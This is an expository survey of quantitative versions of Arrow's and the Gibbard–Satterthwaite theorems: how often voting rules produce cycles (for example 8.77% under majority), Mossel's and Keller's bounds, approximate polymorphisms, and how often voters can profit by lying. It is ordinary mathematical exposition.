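Some rules far from a dictatorship still produce fewer cycles than majority voting in a large electorate. For example, a majority vote among three fixed voters, ignoring everybody else, produces a cycle with probability 5.56% however many people vote. To exclude such rules, Kalai first considered symmetric ones, in which no voter has a special position. More precisely, for any two voters, some reshuffling of the electorate puts one in the other's place and leaves the rule unchanged. Majority rule, the 51 equal states and tribes with groups of equal size are all symmetric.

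In a symmetric rule every voter has the same coefficient c, so W₁ = nc². Here nc is the average of the product of f(x) and the sum of the votes, which is at most the average absolute value of that sum, about √(2n/π). W₁ is therefore at most 2/π, or 0.637, plus an error that vanishes as n grows, as the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) conclude. Majority rule reaches this limit because its outcome always has the same sign as the sum. Kalai's lower bound then gives P ≥ (2/9)(1 − 2/π), or 8.08%, for large electorates.

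*A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (Yu, 2026) bounds W₁ without assuming full symmetry. It assumes only that θ, the largest |cᵢ|, is small, and proves that W₁ is at most 2/π plus a constant times θ². Earlier bounds had an error proportional to θ. For majority rule, W₁ exceeds 2/π by about θ²/2, so no bound can have an error that shrinks faster than θ².

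The lower bound of 8.08% is still below majority rule's 8.77% because it is computed as if all the weight above level 1, a share of 0.363, were at level 3. Majority rule has only 0.106 there in the limit, and the rest is at higher levels, where it does little to reduce P. A rule could conceivably have as much weight as majority at level 1 and more at level 3, and so produce fewer paradoxes.

The "majority is stablest" theorem of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz rules this out. Its name comes from a problem about errors in counting votes between two alternatives. If a faulty machine independently flips each vote with probability 1%, the wrong side wins a majority vote about 6.4% of the time in a large, evenly divided electorate. When 51 equal states decide the election instead, O'Donnell calculates that sufficiently rare errors change the winner about 5.7 times as often as under a direct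 majority. The noise stability of f is the average of f(x)f(y), where x is the list of true votes and y the list of recorded ones. If each true vote has correlation ρ with the recorded one, the noise stability is the sum of ρʲWⱼ, which is the sum in Kalai's formula when ρ = −1/3.

The theorem concerns rules in which every voter's influence, the probability that changing that voter's input changes the outcome, is close to zero. In a majority vote among 101 people, each person has an influence of about 8%, and among a million it is about 0.08%. A dictator's influence is 100%, and each of the three fixed voters above has an influence of 50%. If f is balanced, ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the largest influence tends to zero, the theorem bounds the noise stability by

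(2/π) arcsin ρ

plus an error that tends to zero. This is the limiting value for majority rule, so no such rule withstands random errors appreciably better.

A companion bound for negative ρ shows that E[f(x)f(y)] can't be appreciably below −(2/π) arcsin(1/3). Substituting this into P = 1/4 + (3/4)E[f(x)f(y)] gives the limit of 8.77% as a lower bound. The same conclusion holds if f, g and h are different balanced functions, because the noise stabilities of f and g at ρ = 1/3 limit how negative the average of f(x)g(y) can be. So, at least when voters rank at random, majority asymptotically minimises the probability of a paradox among balanced rules that satisfy IIA and give no voter much influence.

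### Three alternatives and fair coin tosses

Kalai's formula depends on having three alternatives, because a cycle means that three signs agree only in that case. With four alternatives, any of the four triples may form a cycle. The formula gives the probability that a particular triple cycles, which is a lower bound on the probability of a paradox, but it doesn't give the probability that at least one triple cycles. Under majority rule, as the number of voters grows, the probability approaches 8.77% for a particular triple and 26.0% for at least one of the four.

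Balance is the more serious restriction. Many organisations deliberately favour the status quo, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority to change their rules. Under impartial culture a large electorate almost never reaches two thirds, so the two outcomes are far from equally likely. Majority rule is also unbalanced when some alternatives are more popular than others. Keller extended the formula to independent voters whose six possible rankings are not all equally likely, but each ranking must still be as likely as its reverse, so each voter is equally likely to prefer either alternative in any pair.

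If the rule uses the same function for all three pairs, a lack of balance only makes paradoxes more likely, because W₀ enters the formula with a positive sign. But if f, g and h can differ, a rule may avoid paradoxes without a dictator. For example, if f is always +1 and g is always −1, A and C both beat B regardless of the votes, and a majority vote can decide between A and C. The result is always a ranking and no voter is a dictator, though the rule violates unanimity. A theorem without the balance assumption must therefore exempt rules close to this one as well as near-dictatorships.

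Kalai's estimate also becomes too weak when the functions are unbalanced. For balanced functions, the lowest possible values of the three averages add up to exactly −1, so P cannot be negative. Now suppose a rule puts A above B with probability 80% and C above B with probability 80%, while A against C is a fair coin toss. The same method then gives only P ≥ −2.7%, which is true of any probability. Keller showed that any proof from this formula must use the signs of the coefficients, because their sizes alone cannot rule out a negative value.

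For unbalanced rules, P need not be proportional to the distance from the nearest rule that avoids paradoxes. In an example of Keller's with an odd number n of voters, A beats B only if everyone prefers A to B, B beats C unless everyone prefers C to B, and a majority decides between C and A. B nearly always comes first. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, every voter must rank A above B, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and a majority of them must also rank C above A. A voter who ranks A above B ranks C above A with probability only 1/3. The reverse cycle is equally unlikely. With 101 voters, the total probability of a paradox is less than 0.3% of 2⁻¹⁰¹, although the rule's distance from one that always puts B first is about twice 2⁻¹⁰¹. Mossel reports several failed attempts, including his own, to extend Kalai's direct calculation to unbalanced rules. He removed the assumption that the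 rule is balanced in 2009, but only by using other tools.

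## 2009 to 2012: Arrow's theorem with a probability attached

Mossel's 2009 theorem covers every rule that satisfies IIA, balanced or not, with any number of alternatives. For three alternatives under impartial culture, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any IIA rule with a paradox probability below δ differs from some paradox-free rule on less than a fraction ε of profiles. With k alternatives, the bound on that fraction is k²ε. δ depends on ε but not on the number of voters.

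The converse is easy, since a rule that agrees with a paradox-free rule on 99% of profiles can produce paradoxes only on the other 1%. An IIA rule therefore avoids paradoxes on almost all profiles if and only if it is close to a rule that always avoids them. Mossel points out that this gives a simple way to test an unknown IIA rule on random profiles. If the rule keeps returning rankings, it must be close to a paradox-free rule.

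### The paradox-free rules

Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, gives the complete list of IIA rules that never produce a paradox when voters submit strict rankings. Each of them divides the alternatives into blocks and always ranks the blocks in the same order, whatever the votes. What happens inside a block depends on its size:

- A block of one alternative needs no decision.
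- In a block of two, any function of the voters' preferences between the two will do, provided either can win.
- In a block of three or more, the rule follows one voter's ranking or always reverses it. Different blocks can have different dictators.

With four alternatives, for example, a rule may always put A and B above C and D, decide between A and B by majority, and decide between C and D by a two-thirds majority. With three alternatives, the list consists of dictatorships, reversed dictatorships, fixed rankings, and rules that keep one alternative at the top or bottom and let the voters order the other two. If every alternative can beat every other on some profile, there is only one block, and the list shrinks to 2n rules, one dictatorship and one reversed dictatorship for each voter.

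A theorem saying that every rule with a low paradox probability is close to a dictatorship would be false. Suppose A is the status quo, which B or C can beat only with two thirds of the votes, while a simple majority decides between B and C. With 101 voters who rank at random, a given challenger gets the 68 votes it needs in about one in 3,000 profiles. A cycle can occur only if a challenger beats A, so the paradox probability is below 0.1%. Yet the rule puts A first in more than 99.9% of profiles, while a dictator does so in only a third. The rule therefore differs from every dictatorship on about two thirds of profiles or more. It is close instead to the rule that always puts A first and orders B and C by majority, which never produces a paradox.

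Adding unanimity to the assumptions isn't enough to get a conclusion closer to Arrow's. For example, one rule ranks A, B, C in that order but reverses any pair on which all voters hold the opposite preference. It satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator, but in a large electorate it almost always returns ABC. It is enough to assume instead that the rule ranks each alternative above each other one with probability at least ε. If such a rule on three alternatives is also ε-far from every dictatorship, its paradox probability is at least δ.

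### Two voters who can tip different pairs

Mossel's proof begins with a lemma that Salvador Barberà used in a 1980 proof of Arrow's theorem. A voter is pivotal for a pair if changing that voter's preference on the pair would change the group's. By the lemma, if voter 1 is pivotal for A against B on some profile, and voter 2 is pivotal for B against C on the same profile, then these two voters can create a cycle while everyone else's ranking stays the same.

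Voter 1 moves C to the top or the bottom, whichever preserves their preference between B and C. This puts A and B next to each other in voter 1's ranking, so voter 1 can swap them without affecting any other pair. In the same way, voter 2 moves A to the top or the bottom, preserves their preference between A and B, and can then swap B and C freely. The group's choice between A and C is now fixed. If C beats A, voter 1 makes A beat B and voter 2 makes B beat C, which creates a cycle. If A beats C, they create the reverse cycle by making B beat A and C beat B.

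To estimate how often aggregation fails, one needs to know how often both voters are pivotal at once. Suppose one has an influence of at least ε on the choice between A and B, and the other has an influence of at least ε on the choice between B and C. If the two events were independent, both would occur with probability at least ε². But they depend on everybody's preferences over these two pairs, which are correlated within each voter's ranking. In principle, this correlation could prevent both voters from being pivotal at once.

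Reverse hypercontractivity, an inequality that Christer Borell published in 1982, rules this out. A voter's preference between A and B only partly predicts their preference between B and C. As a result, an event that depends on the electorate's preferences between A and B must sometimes coincide with one that depends on its preferences between B and C, unless one of the events is very rare. Under impartial culture, where the correlation is −1/3, two such events that each have probability ε coincide with probability at least ε³.

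The events that coincide least often are lopsided results that the consistency of individual rankings makes harder to achieve together. Suppose A beats B by a margin so wide that it occurs in only 5% of profiles, and B beats C by an equally rare margin. If these events were independent, they would coincide in 0.25% of profiles. In a large electorate they coincide in about 0.035%, and the inequality guarantees at least 0.0125%.

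Whenever both voters are pivotal, at least one of the 36 combinations of their rankings gives a cycle. The probability of a paradox is therefore at least ε³/36. If each voter has an influence of ε = 10% on their pair, a paradox occurs in at least one profile in 36,000.

This argument alone proves the theorem when the paradox probability is extremely small. If every voter's influence on a pair is below ε/n, the result for that pair is almost certain in advance, because an uncertain result has to depend on some voter. Mossel deduces that, for ε below 1/324, an IIA rule on three alternatives with a paradox probability below ε³/(36n³) is within 10ε of a paradox-free rule. With 1,000 voters, any rule that is more than 1% away from every paradox-free rule has a paradox probability of at least 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰. This bound is far larger than 6⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but it still shrinks as the number of voters grows.

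### Electorates without influential voters

In a majority vote, each person's influence falls like 1/√n, so the bound ε³/36 tends to zero even though the rate of majority cycles rises towards 8.77%. Rules of this kind need a different argument, so Mossel first replaces the ballots with Gaussian variables, which represent the margins within large groups of voters and have the usual correlation of −1/3. This version of the problem has no individual ballots, so no voter can be a dictator. The paradox probability is then at least (ε/2)¹⁸, unless some alternative comes first, or last, with probability above 1 − ε.

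The exponent of 18 comes from using Borell's inequality twice. A rule that almost always puts A above B can't also put C above B almost always, or B would nearly always come last. Nor can it put A above C almost always, or A would nearly always come first. So B beats C with probability at least ε/2, and C beats A with probability at least ε/2. The first use of the inequality shows that both happen together with probability at least (ε/2)³. The second use combines this joint event with the event that A beats B. Their correlation is stronger, so the lower bound on the probability that all three happen is the sixth power of (ε/2)³, which is (ε/2)¹⁸.

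Mossel returns to real ballots using a strong form of the "majority is stablest" theorem, which allows a comparison with threshold rules, where A beats B if its margin exceeds a fixed number. If no voter has a noticeable influence on more than one pair, each of the three averages in Kalai's formula is at least as large, up to a small error, as under threshold rules with the same chances of winning. The Gaussian result covers threshold rules, so it gives a lower bound for the original rule too.

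The error has to be smaller than the Gaussian bound, which is a high power of ε. The threshold for a "noticeable" influence must therefore be exponentially small in a power of 1/ε. Mossel identifies this step as the reason δ is so small.

In the remaining case, one voter may matter for several pairs and nobody else matters for any. Mossel fixes that voter's ranking, which can be any of six, and studies the rule this leaves for the other voters. If one of these six rules cycles often, the full rule cycles at least a sixth as often. Otherwise, for each of the six rankings, some alternative almost always comes first or almost always comes last. Making each almost certain pairwise outcome certain then gives a rule that never cycles, so it must be on the list, and it differs from the original on few profiles. Dictatorships fall under this case because fixing the dictator's ranking determines the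 outcome.

For more than three alternatives, Mossel applies the theorem to every set of three and combines the results, which produces the factor k².

### How small is δ?

Mossel's proof gives

δ = exp(−C/ε²¹),

where C is a positive constant that the paper doesn't specify. If C were 1, a rule that is 10% away from the list would have a guaranteed paradox probability of exp(−10²¹). Arrow's 6⁻ⁿ is larger than this for any electorate of fewer than about 5 × 10²⁰ people. Mossel did not think the formula was the best possible and expected the true δ to be a fixed power of ε.

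Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, proved this with δ = Cε³ for three alternatives and C(ε/k²)³ for k. The new part of the proof covers rules for which the result of at least one pairwise comparison is almost certain. For these, Keller rewrites Kalai's formula as a sum of positive and negative terms. Borell's inequality bounds the positive terms from below, the older Bonami–Beckner inequality bounds the negative ones from above, and the positive terms are larger. For all other rules, Keller relies on Mossel's theorem.

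The cube cannot be improved, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose A always beats C, B beats A only with a majority so large that it occurs with probability ε, and C beats B only with an equally rare majority. This rule differs from every paradox-free rule on at least a fraction ε of profiles. A cycle requires both rare majorities at once, and they rarely occur together because a voter who prefers B to A has a one-in-three chance of preferring C to B. If ε is 1% and the electorate is large, about 3.5 profiles per million produce a cycle.

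If a rule always ranks A above C, and B needs every vote to beat A, and C needs every vote to beat B, then the only profile that produces a paradox is the one in which all voters rank C, B, A. Its probability is exactly 6⁻ⁿ, so some rules attain the minimum that Arrow's theorem allows. This rule fixes the outcome for one pair, but Keller has a stronger bound for rules in which every pair is at least ε-far both from a fixed outcome and from the decision of a single voter. Their paradox probability is at least a constant times a power of ε, and the exponent approaches 9/8 as ε shrinks. So if no pair is predetermined or decided by one voter, the paradox probability can't be much below 0.458ⁿ. An earlier example of Keller's, in which A needs every vote to beat B, comes close, with a paradox probability of at most 0.471ⁿ.

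None of this provides a usable number for an ordinary rule, because of the constant in Cε³. For three alternatives, the proof guarantees a paradox probability of ε³/50,000 only for rules that are closer than 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³ to the list. Two different IIA rules for n voters differ on at least a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of profiles, so only electorates of more than half a million people can have such a rule outside the list. For every other rule the guarantee is

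exp(−C′ × 2^10,500,063),

where C′ is Mossel's unspecified constant. Nobody can calculate from these theorems how often an IIA rule must fail if it is, say, 10% away from the list. What they establish is that the minimum is positive and doesn't fall to zero as the electorate grows. A direct calculation for a particular rule, such as the 8.77% for majority, tells one far more about that rule. Keller names a proof with a reasonable constant as one of the main problems left open.

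### Rules that always return a ranking

The Borda count has a paradox probability of zero and is not on the list, so it must violate IIA. For example, if three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 12 points to 11. If those two voters switch to B, A, C, then A beats B by 13 points to 12, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

Such reversals are common under impartial culture. Suppose we keep every voter's preference between A and B in a random profile but redraw the position of C in every ranking. A voter's scores for A and B differ by two points if C lies between them, which has probability 1/3, and by one point otherwise. This difference has mean 4/3 and mean square 2, so the Borda margins between A and B before and after the redraw have a correlation of (4/3)²/2 = 8/9. In a large electorate they have opposite signs with probability arccos(8/9)/π,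 or 15.1%. Borda avoids cycles, but its ranking of A and B reverses this often when only C's position is redrawn.

Perhaps another rule could always return a ranking and violate IIA only very rarely. Keller wrote that the theorems of Kalai, Mossel and Keller all require exact IIA, and asked for a theorem that doesn't. But Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, credit Kalai and Mossel with proving that if a rule always returns a ranking and satisfies IIA on most profiles, it must agree with a dictatorial rule on most profiles.

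A version of this follows from Mossel's theorem in a few lines, although it isn't explicit in the theorems in those papers. Let F be a rule on three alternatives that always returns a ranking. Suppose that redrawing the position of the third alternative, as in the Borda calculation, reverses F's ranking of any given pair with probability at most η. Let G be the rule that, for each possible list of the voters' preferences between A and B, ranks A and B in whichever order F gives more often, and treats the other two pairs in the same way. Then G satisfies IIA exactly. It disagrees with F on each pair with probability at most η, so the two rules differ on at most a fraction 3η of profiles. Since F never cycles, G cycles with probability at most 3η. If 3η is below δ(ε), Mossel's theorem implies that G is within ε of a paradox-free rule, and F is then within ε + 3η of the same rule.

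Relaxing IIA slightly therefore does not avoid Arrow's theorem, although the resulting rule may be close to any rule on the list, not only to a dictatorship. The argument relies on the same unknown constants, so it does not determine how small η can be for a given rule. It does show that, in a large electorate under impartial culture, any rule that always returns a ranking must differ from majority rule on at least 8.77% of profiles, because majority rule produces cycles on that many.

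Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, require a legitimate outcome every time and relax a version of IIA instead. Their theorems cover settings from choosing a single winner to producing a complete ranking. Their main tool is representation theory, which they use to study functions of rankings through the symmetries of the set of all permutations.

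### From rankings to other judgments

In Kalai's formulation, each voter ranks three alternatives by answering three yes/no questions, and a voter's three answers cannot all be the same. The group then settles each question separately. Many other collective decisions have this form, with a different constraint on the answers.

Suppose three people must judge two claims and the statement that both are true. One accepts both claims, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Each claim has a majority, but only one person in three accepts that both are true. This is called the doctrinal paradox. If people accept each claim independently with probability 1/2, it occurs in 9.4% of cases with three people and approaches 25% in large groups. In a large group, both claims win a majority about a quarter of the time, but the combined statement almost never does, because only about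 a quarter of the people accept both claims.

A collection of voting functions, one per question, is a polymorphism of the constraint if consistent voters always produce a consistent group, and an approximate polymorphism if they do so with high probability. The paradox-free rules are the polymorphisms of rankings, and by Mossel's theorem every approximate polymorphism of rankings is close to an exact one. Chase, Filmus and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Polymorphisms*, studied problems in which the last answer is a fixed function of the others and the group uses the same voting function for every question. They proved that, with one family of exceptions, a voting function that is almost always consistent must be close to a constant, to one voter's answer or its reverse, or to an exact polymorphism.

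There is an exception when the last statement is that the two claims are not both true. Among random voters, about half say yes to each claim and about three quarters say yes to the last statement. Consider a function that returns yes only if voters 1 and 2 both say yes, but requires only one of them when more than 60% of the electorate says yes. In a large electorate its results are almost always consistent, although the only exact polymorphisms here are dictatorships. This works because the share of yes votes is enough to tell a claim from the last statement, so the function can apply a different rule to each.

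Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, remove the exception by allowing a different voting function for each question. They prove that, for every constraint on yes/no answers, approximate polymorphisms are close to exact ones. Voters still answer independently of one another, but instead of impartial culture, their answers can follow any distribution that gives every consistent set of answers a positive probability. The δ is even worse, since 1/δ grows like a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), that gets taller as ε shrinks. They conjecture that δ can be a power of ε in general. For rankings, Keller's example shows that the exponent can't be below three.

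They also allow questions with more than two possible answers, provided that for each question, some consistent set of answers stays consistent however the answer to that question is changed. Rankings with ties meet this condition, because a voter who places A and B next to each other can prefer either one or be indifferent without disturbing the rest of the ranking. Mossel and Tamuz had already found all the IIA rules that always return a ranking when ties are allowed. Apart from fixed orderings and permanent ties, these rules work like a chain of command. In their example, a chief executive ranks the options, and pairs on which the executive is indifferent go to a subordinate or, for some pairs, to a majority vote of the staff. Together the two results imply that if an IIA rule for ballots with ties almost always returns a consistent ranking, it is close to one of the rules Mossel and Tamuz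 found.

In May 2026, *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) applied the same method to groups that must sort m objects into n categories, deciding each object separately and leaving no category empty. With three objects and two categories, this is the same problem as ranking three alternatives, because in both cases three yes/no answers must not all be the same. For example, if three examiners each pass two of three candidates and each fails a different one, the majority passes all three and the "fail" category is empty. If all six permitted classifications are equally likely, majority voting leaves a category empty in 5.56% of cases with three voters and in 8.77% in the limit as the number of voters grows, exactly as often as it produces cycles when ranking three alternatives.

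Filmus's theorem covers all cases with at least two categories and at least as many objects as categories, except two objects in two categories. It assumes that voters draw their classifications independently from one distribution, which treats the categories alike and gives every permitted classification a positive probability. Suppose the group fills every category with probability at least 1 − δ, and puts no object in any one category with probability 1 − ε or more. Then one voter's classification, perhaps with the categories relabelled, matches the group's on each object with probability at least 1 − ε. As in Mossel's theorem, δ doesn't depend on the number of voters. When there are exactly as many objects as categories, as in giving each of five people one of five tasks, Filmus proves an explicit bound, showing that a rule that fails with a small probability p is within a constant times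 p^(1/4) of a rule that never fails.

Consistency doesn't require a dictator in a related problem, where a group sorts objects into any number of clusters by deciding, for each pair, whether the two belong together. The group's decisions are always consistent if it joins two objects exactly when every member of a fixed committee would join them. Filmus shows that, for three or more objects, a rule that is almost always consistent must be close to a committee rule of this kind, unless it almost always separates some pair. The committee has to be small however many people vote, because the members of a large one would almost never all agree to join two objects.

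## 2008 to 2015: how often a single voter can profit by lying

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that on some profile, some voter can gain by misreporting, but that voter still has to find a false ranking that works. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that the difficulty of this search might protect elections from manipulation. Twenty alternatives allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, too many for a voter to search without a shortcut. From 2008 onwards, quantitative versions of the theorem tested this suggestion by estimating how often a voter can gain by lying and how easily a voter could find such a lie by chance.

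### Hard in the worst case

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding a profitable misreport is NP-hard under one voting rule, second-order Copeland. A method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve the travelling salesman problem and many others for which computer scientists believe no method is fast on every input. Bartholdi and Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote (STV), which Australia uses for its House of Representatives. STV repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choices, so a manipulator has to work out how changing one ballot would affect the whole sequence of eliminations.

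If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, NP-hardness implies that every algorithm for finding a profitable lie is slow on some profiles, but those profiles may be contrived ones that no election would produce. To deter manipulation, the search would have to be hard on most profiles, or at least on typical ones. There would also have to be many alternatives, because with three a voter has only five false rankings to try.

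Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, reported experiments with STV and the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one alternative. The votes were uniformly random, correlated in various ways, or taken from real elections. In almost all of the many millions of elections tested, a computer could easily find a manipulation or prove that there was none. Even the worst case is manageable for STV when there are few alternatives. The best published upper bound for a single manipulator was about 1.62ᵏ search steps for k alternatives, or some 15,500 steps for 20 alternatives.

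*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends worst-case results as a natural first step, since asking how often a problem is hard is pointless if it is always easy. It also warns that showing a problem is often easy doesn't show that the average running time is short. For example, a method that is instant on all but one profile in a million, but needs 10³⁰ steps on that one, averages 10²⁴ steps.

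Experiments and algorithms also deal with one voting rule at a time, and another rule might be harder to manipulate. The quantitative theorems cover every rule that isn't close to a trivial one. They all assume impartial culture, which is less of a drawback than it might seem. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, point out that if manipulation is easy under uniform votes, anyone who claims that a rule is hard to manipulate under every reasonably varied distribution must justify excluding the uniform one.

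### Three alternatives

Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved the first of these theorems in 2008, for neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. With Keller they later extended it to other rules. Friedgut and colleagues consider a random profile, pick a voter at random and replace that voter's ranking with a random one. If the rule is ε-far from every dictatorship and elects each of the three alternatives with probability at least ε, the voter prefers the new outcome with probability at least

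Cε⁶/n,

where C is a positive constant. For neutral rules the bound improves to C′ε²/n. The share of manipulable profiles is at least as large as this probability, because a random lie can succeed only where some lie does.

The proof turns a rarely manipulable rule into one that nearly satisfies the conditions Arrow's theorem shows to be incompatible. Suppose a voter moves C down without changing the order of A and B, and the winner changes from A to something else. If the first ballot ranks the new winner above A, a voter whose true ranking is the first ballot profits by casting the second. Otherwise, A is still above the new winner after C moves down, so a voter whose true ranking is the second ballot profits by casting the first. If profitable lies are rare, the position of C can therefore have little effect on whether A or B wins.

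The next step is to build a ranking rule that satisfies IIA, much as in the earlier argument about rules that only nearly satisfy it. Given the voters' preferences between two alternatives, the ranking rule puts first whichever of the two wins more often. Its paradox probability is at most 3√(6S), where S is the sum over all voters of the probability that a random lie succeeds. By Keller's version of Arrow's theorem, the paradox probability is also at least of order ε³, so S is at least of order ε⁶. Dividing by n gives the bound for a randomly chosen voter. For neutral rules, Kalai's theorem improves the lower bound on the paradox probability to order ε, so S is at least of order ε².

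C is extremely small because it inherits the constant in Keller's theorem, so the general bound is informative only about how the probability behaves as n grows. C′ has a reasonable size. Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that neither bound directly addresses the hope that manipulation is hard to compute, because with three alternatives a voter can try every ranking.

### Where three regions meet

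Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a theorem for four or more alternatives. If a neutral rule is ε-far from every rule that depends on only one voter's ballot, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε²/(10⁴ n³ k³⁰).

Their proof treats each profile as a point, joined to every profile that differs from it in one ballot. The voting rule divides these points into regions, one for each winner. A manipulable profile must be on the border of its region, because a voter can gain by lying only if the lie changes the winner.

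Much of a border may be harmless. If a voter moves B above A and the winner changes from A to B, the change reflects the voter's new opinion. But if the winner changes from A to B while the voter ranks the two in the same order on both ballots, one of the ballots is a profitable lie. If the voter prefers B, someone who truly holds the first ranking gains by submitting the second. If the voter prefers A, someone who truly holds the second ranking gains by submitting the first.

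Suppose three regions meet at a profile where voter 1 can change the winner from A to B and voter 2 can change it from A to C. Fixing everyone else's ballot leaves a two-voter rule that can elect three alternatives and depends on both ballots. By the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule is manipulable somewhere, so some manipulable profile differs from the meeting point in at most two ballots. With four alternatives, two voters have only 576 possible pairs of ballots, so a sizeable number of meeting points implies a sizeable number of manipulable profiles.

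It is hard to show that three regions often meet. Any region that takes up a fair share of the points must have a long border, but the regions might lie side by side like the stripes of a flag, with no three of them touching at any point. Isaksson and his co-authors deal with this by following paths from one border to another. They start with two neighbouring profiles that elect A and B, and change them one ballot at a time into two neighbouring profiles that elect C and D. No voter's order of A and B changes during the first half of the path, and no voter's order of C and D changes during the second half.

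The winners must change somewhere along the path. If the winner at one of the profiles switches from A to B during the first half, the switch is a suspicious crossing, and one of the ballots involved is a profitable lie. The same is true of a switch between C and D during the second half. Otherwise, at some step, at least three different winners appear among profiles that differ in only two ballots, and the argument about two voters applies. Every path therefore leads to a manipulable profile, even if the regions are arranged in stripes.

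The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Each manipulable profile can account for only a limited number of paths, so many paths require many manipulable profiles. Each of the two borders may be spread over all n voters, so the share guaranteed for any one voter is only of order ε/n. Multiplying the two shares gives ε²/n². The bound loses another factor of n because a path has about 2n steps, and the same profile could appear at any of them.

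This simple version of the argument gives a bound of

ε²/(2n³ k⁶ (k!)²).

The factorial makes the bound shrink very fast as alternatives are added, and a search might be hard when there are many alternatives. To replace the factorial with a power of k, Isaksson and colleagues change ballots by swapping neighbouring alternatives instead of replacing whole rankings. The refined bound is better only when there are at least 20 alternatives. It also shows that the lie can be simple, since it applies to profiles where a voter can profit by rearranging just four adjacent alternatives.

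### Rules that favour some alternatives

Neutrality guarantees that if the border between A and B is long, so is the border between C and D, but it often conflicts with treating all voters alike. Suppose 1,000 voters split into four groups of 250, with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. If we rename A as B, B as C, C as D and D as A, each ranking still has 250 voters. A rule that ignores who cast which ballot must therefore elect the same alternative as before. Since a neutral rule must elect the renamed alternative, which is always a different one, no rule for 1,000 voters and four alternatives can be neutral and treat all voters alike. The Borda count with alphabetical tie-breaking treats all voters alike, so it isn't neutral.

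Other rules are biased on purpose, such as a search engine that combines several lists of results but excludes pages unsuitable for children. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption. Their theorem covers any number of voters and at least three alternatives. If a rule is ε-far from every non-manipulable rule, then the share of manipulable profiles is at least

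ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

The non-manipulable rules are the dictatorships and the rules with at most two possible winners that never penalise an alternative for gaining support.

Without neutrality, the two long borders may share an alternative. For example, voter 1 may often be able to change the winner between A and B, and voter 2 between A and C. If voter 1's power depends almost entirely on how the electorate ranks A against B, and voter 2's on how it ranks A against C, then reverse hypercontractivity (the inequality Mossel had used for Arrow's theorem) shows that both voters often have this power on the same profile. The regions where A, B and C win meet at such a profile.

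Otherwise, one voter's power depends on how ballots place the remaining alternatives. Changing those placements often leads to a manipulable profile nearby. The exception is when fixing the other ballots turns this voter into a dictator over three or more alternatives. Such local dictatorships can't cover nearly all profiles, because the whole rule would then be close to a dictatorship. Mossel and Rácz therefore look for manipulable profiles at the boundaries of these local dictatorships, and find them there.

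### The bounds in numbers

The table applies each bound to 1,000 voters, four alternatives and a rule that is 10% away from the exceptions, if the bound's theorem covers that case.

| Theorem | Alternatives | Rules | Lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles | n = 1,000, k = 4, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | 3 or more | any | (k!)⁻ⁿ | 10⁻¹³⁸⁰ |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | any | Cε⁶/n | – |
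| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | neutral | C′ε²/n | – |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | neutral | ε²/(10⁴ n³ k³⁰) | 10⁻³³ |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | any | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶) | 10⁻³⁵⁵ |

Both of the newer bounds for four alternatives are much larger than the trivial one when there are many voters, but they are still far too small to matter in any election. The last bound is smaller than the trivial one when there are fewer than about 225 voters.

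The numbers reflect the methods of proof more than the behaviour of voting rules. For four alternatives, the factorial bound for neutral rules gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻³³. Mossel and Rácz also have a factorial bound, which gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁵⁵. That bound measures distance from the set of all rules that depend on one ballot or have at most two possible winners. The set includes some manipulable rules, such as one that always elects a particular voter's last choice. Measuring distance from only the non-manipulable rules requires a further step, which accounts for most of the enormous powers in the final bound. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them.

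### What "non-negligible" means

These papers describe the probability of a successful lie as non-negligible, which in computer science means that it doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. So n⁻⁶⁷ is non-negligible and 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, even though 2⁻ⁿ is about 10¹⁰⁴ times larger for 100 voters. Because the term describes how the probability behaves as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow, a non-negligible probability can still be far too small to notice.

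A random lie succeeds with non-negligible probability because there are few simple lies to choose from. Suppose there are n voters and k alternatives, and some voter can gain by rearranging four adjacent alternatives. A random attempt picks the right voter with probability at least 1/n, the right four places with probability at least 1/k, and the right order with probability at least 1/24. The chance of success on a random profile is therefore at least the share of such profiles divided by 24nk. Since that share is at least an inverse polynomial in n and k, so is the chance of success.

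The attempt requires only the ability to compute the winner for any set of ballots, without any insight into how the rule works. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness cannot completely hide manipulations. The theorems guarantee that some profitable lies are easy to find, but not that most are. On other manipulable profiles, every profitable lie might still be very hard to find.

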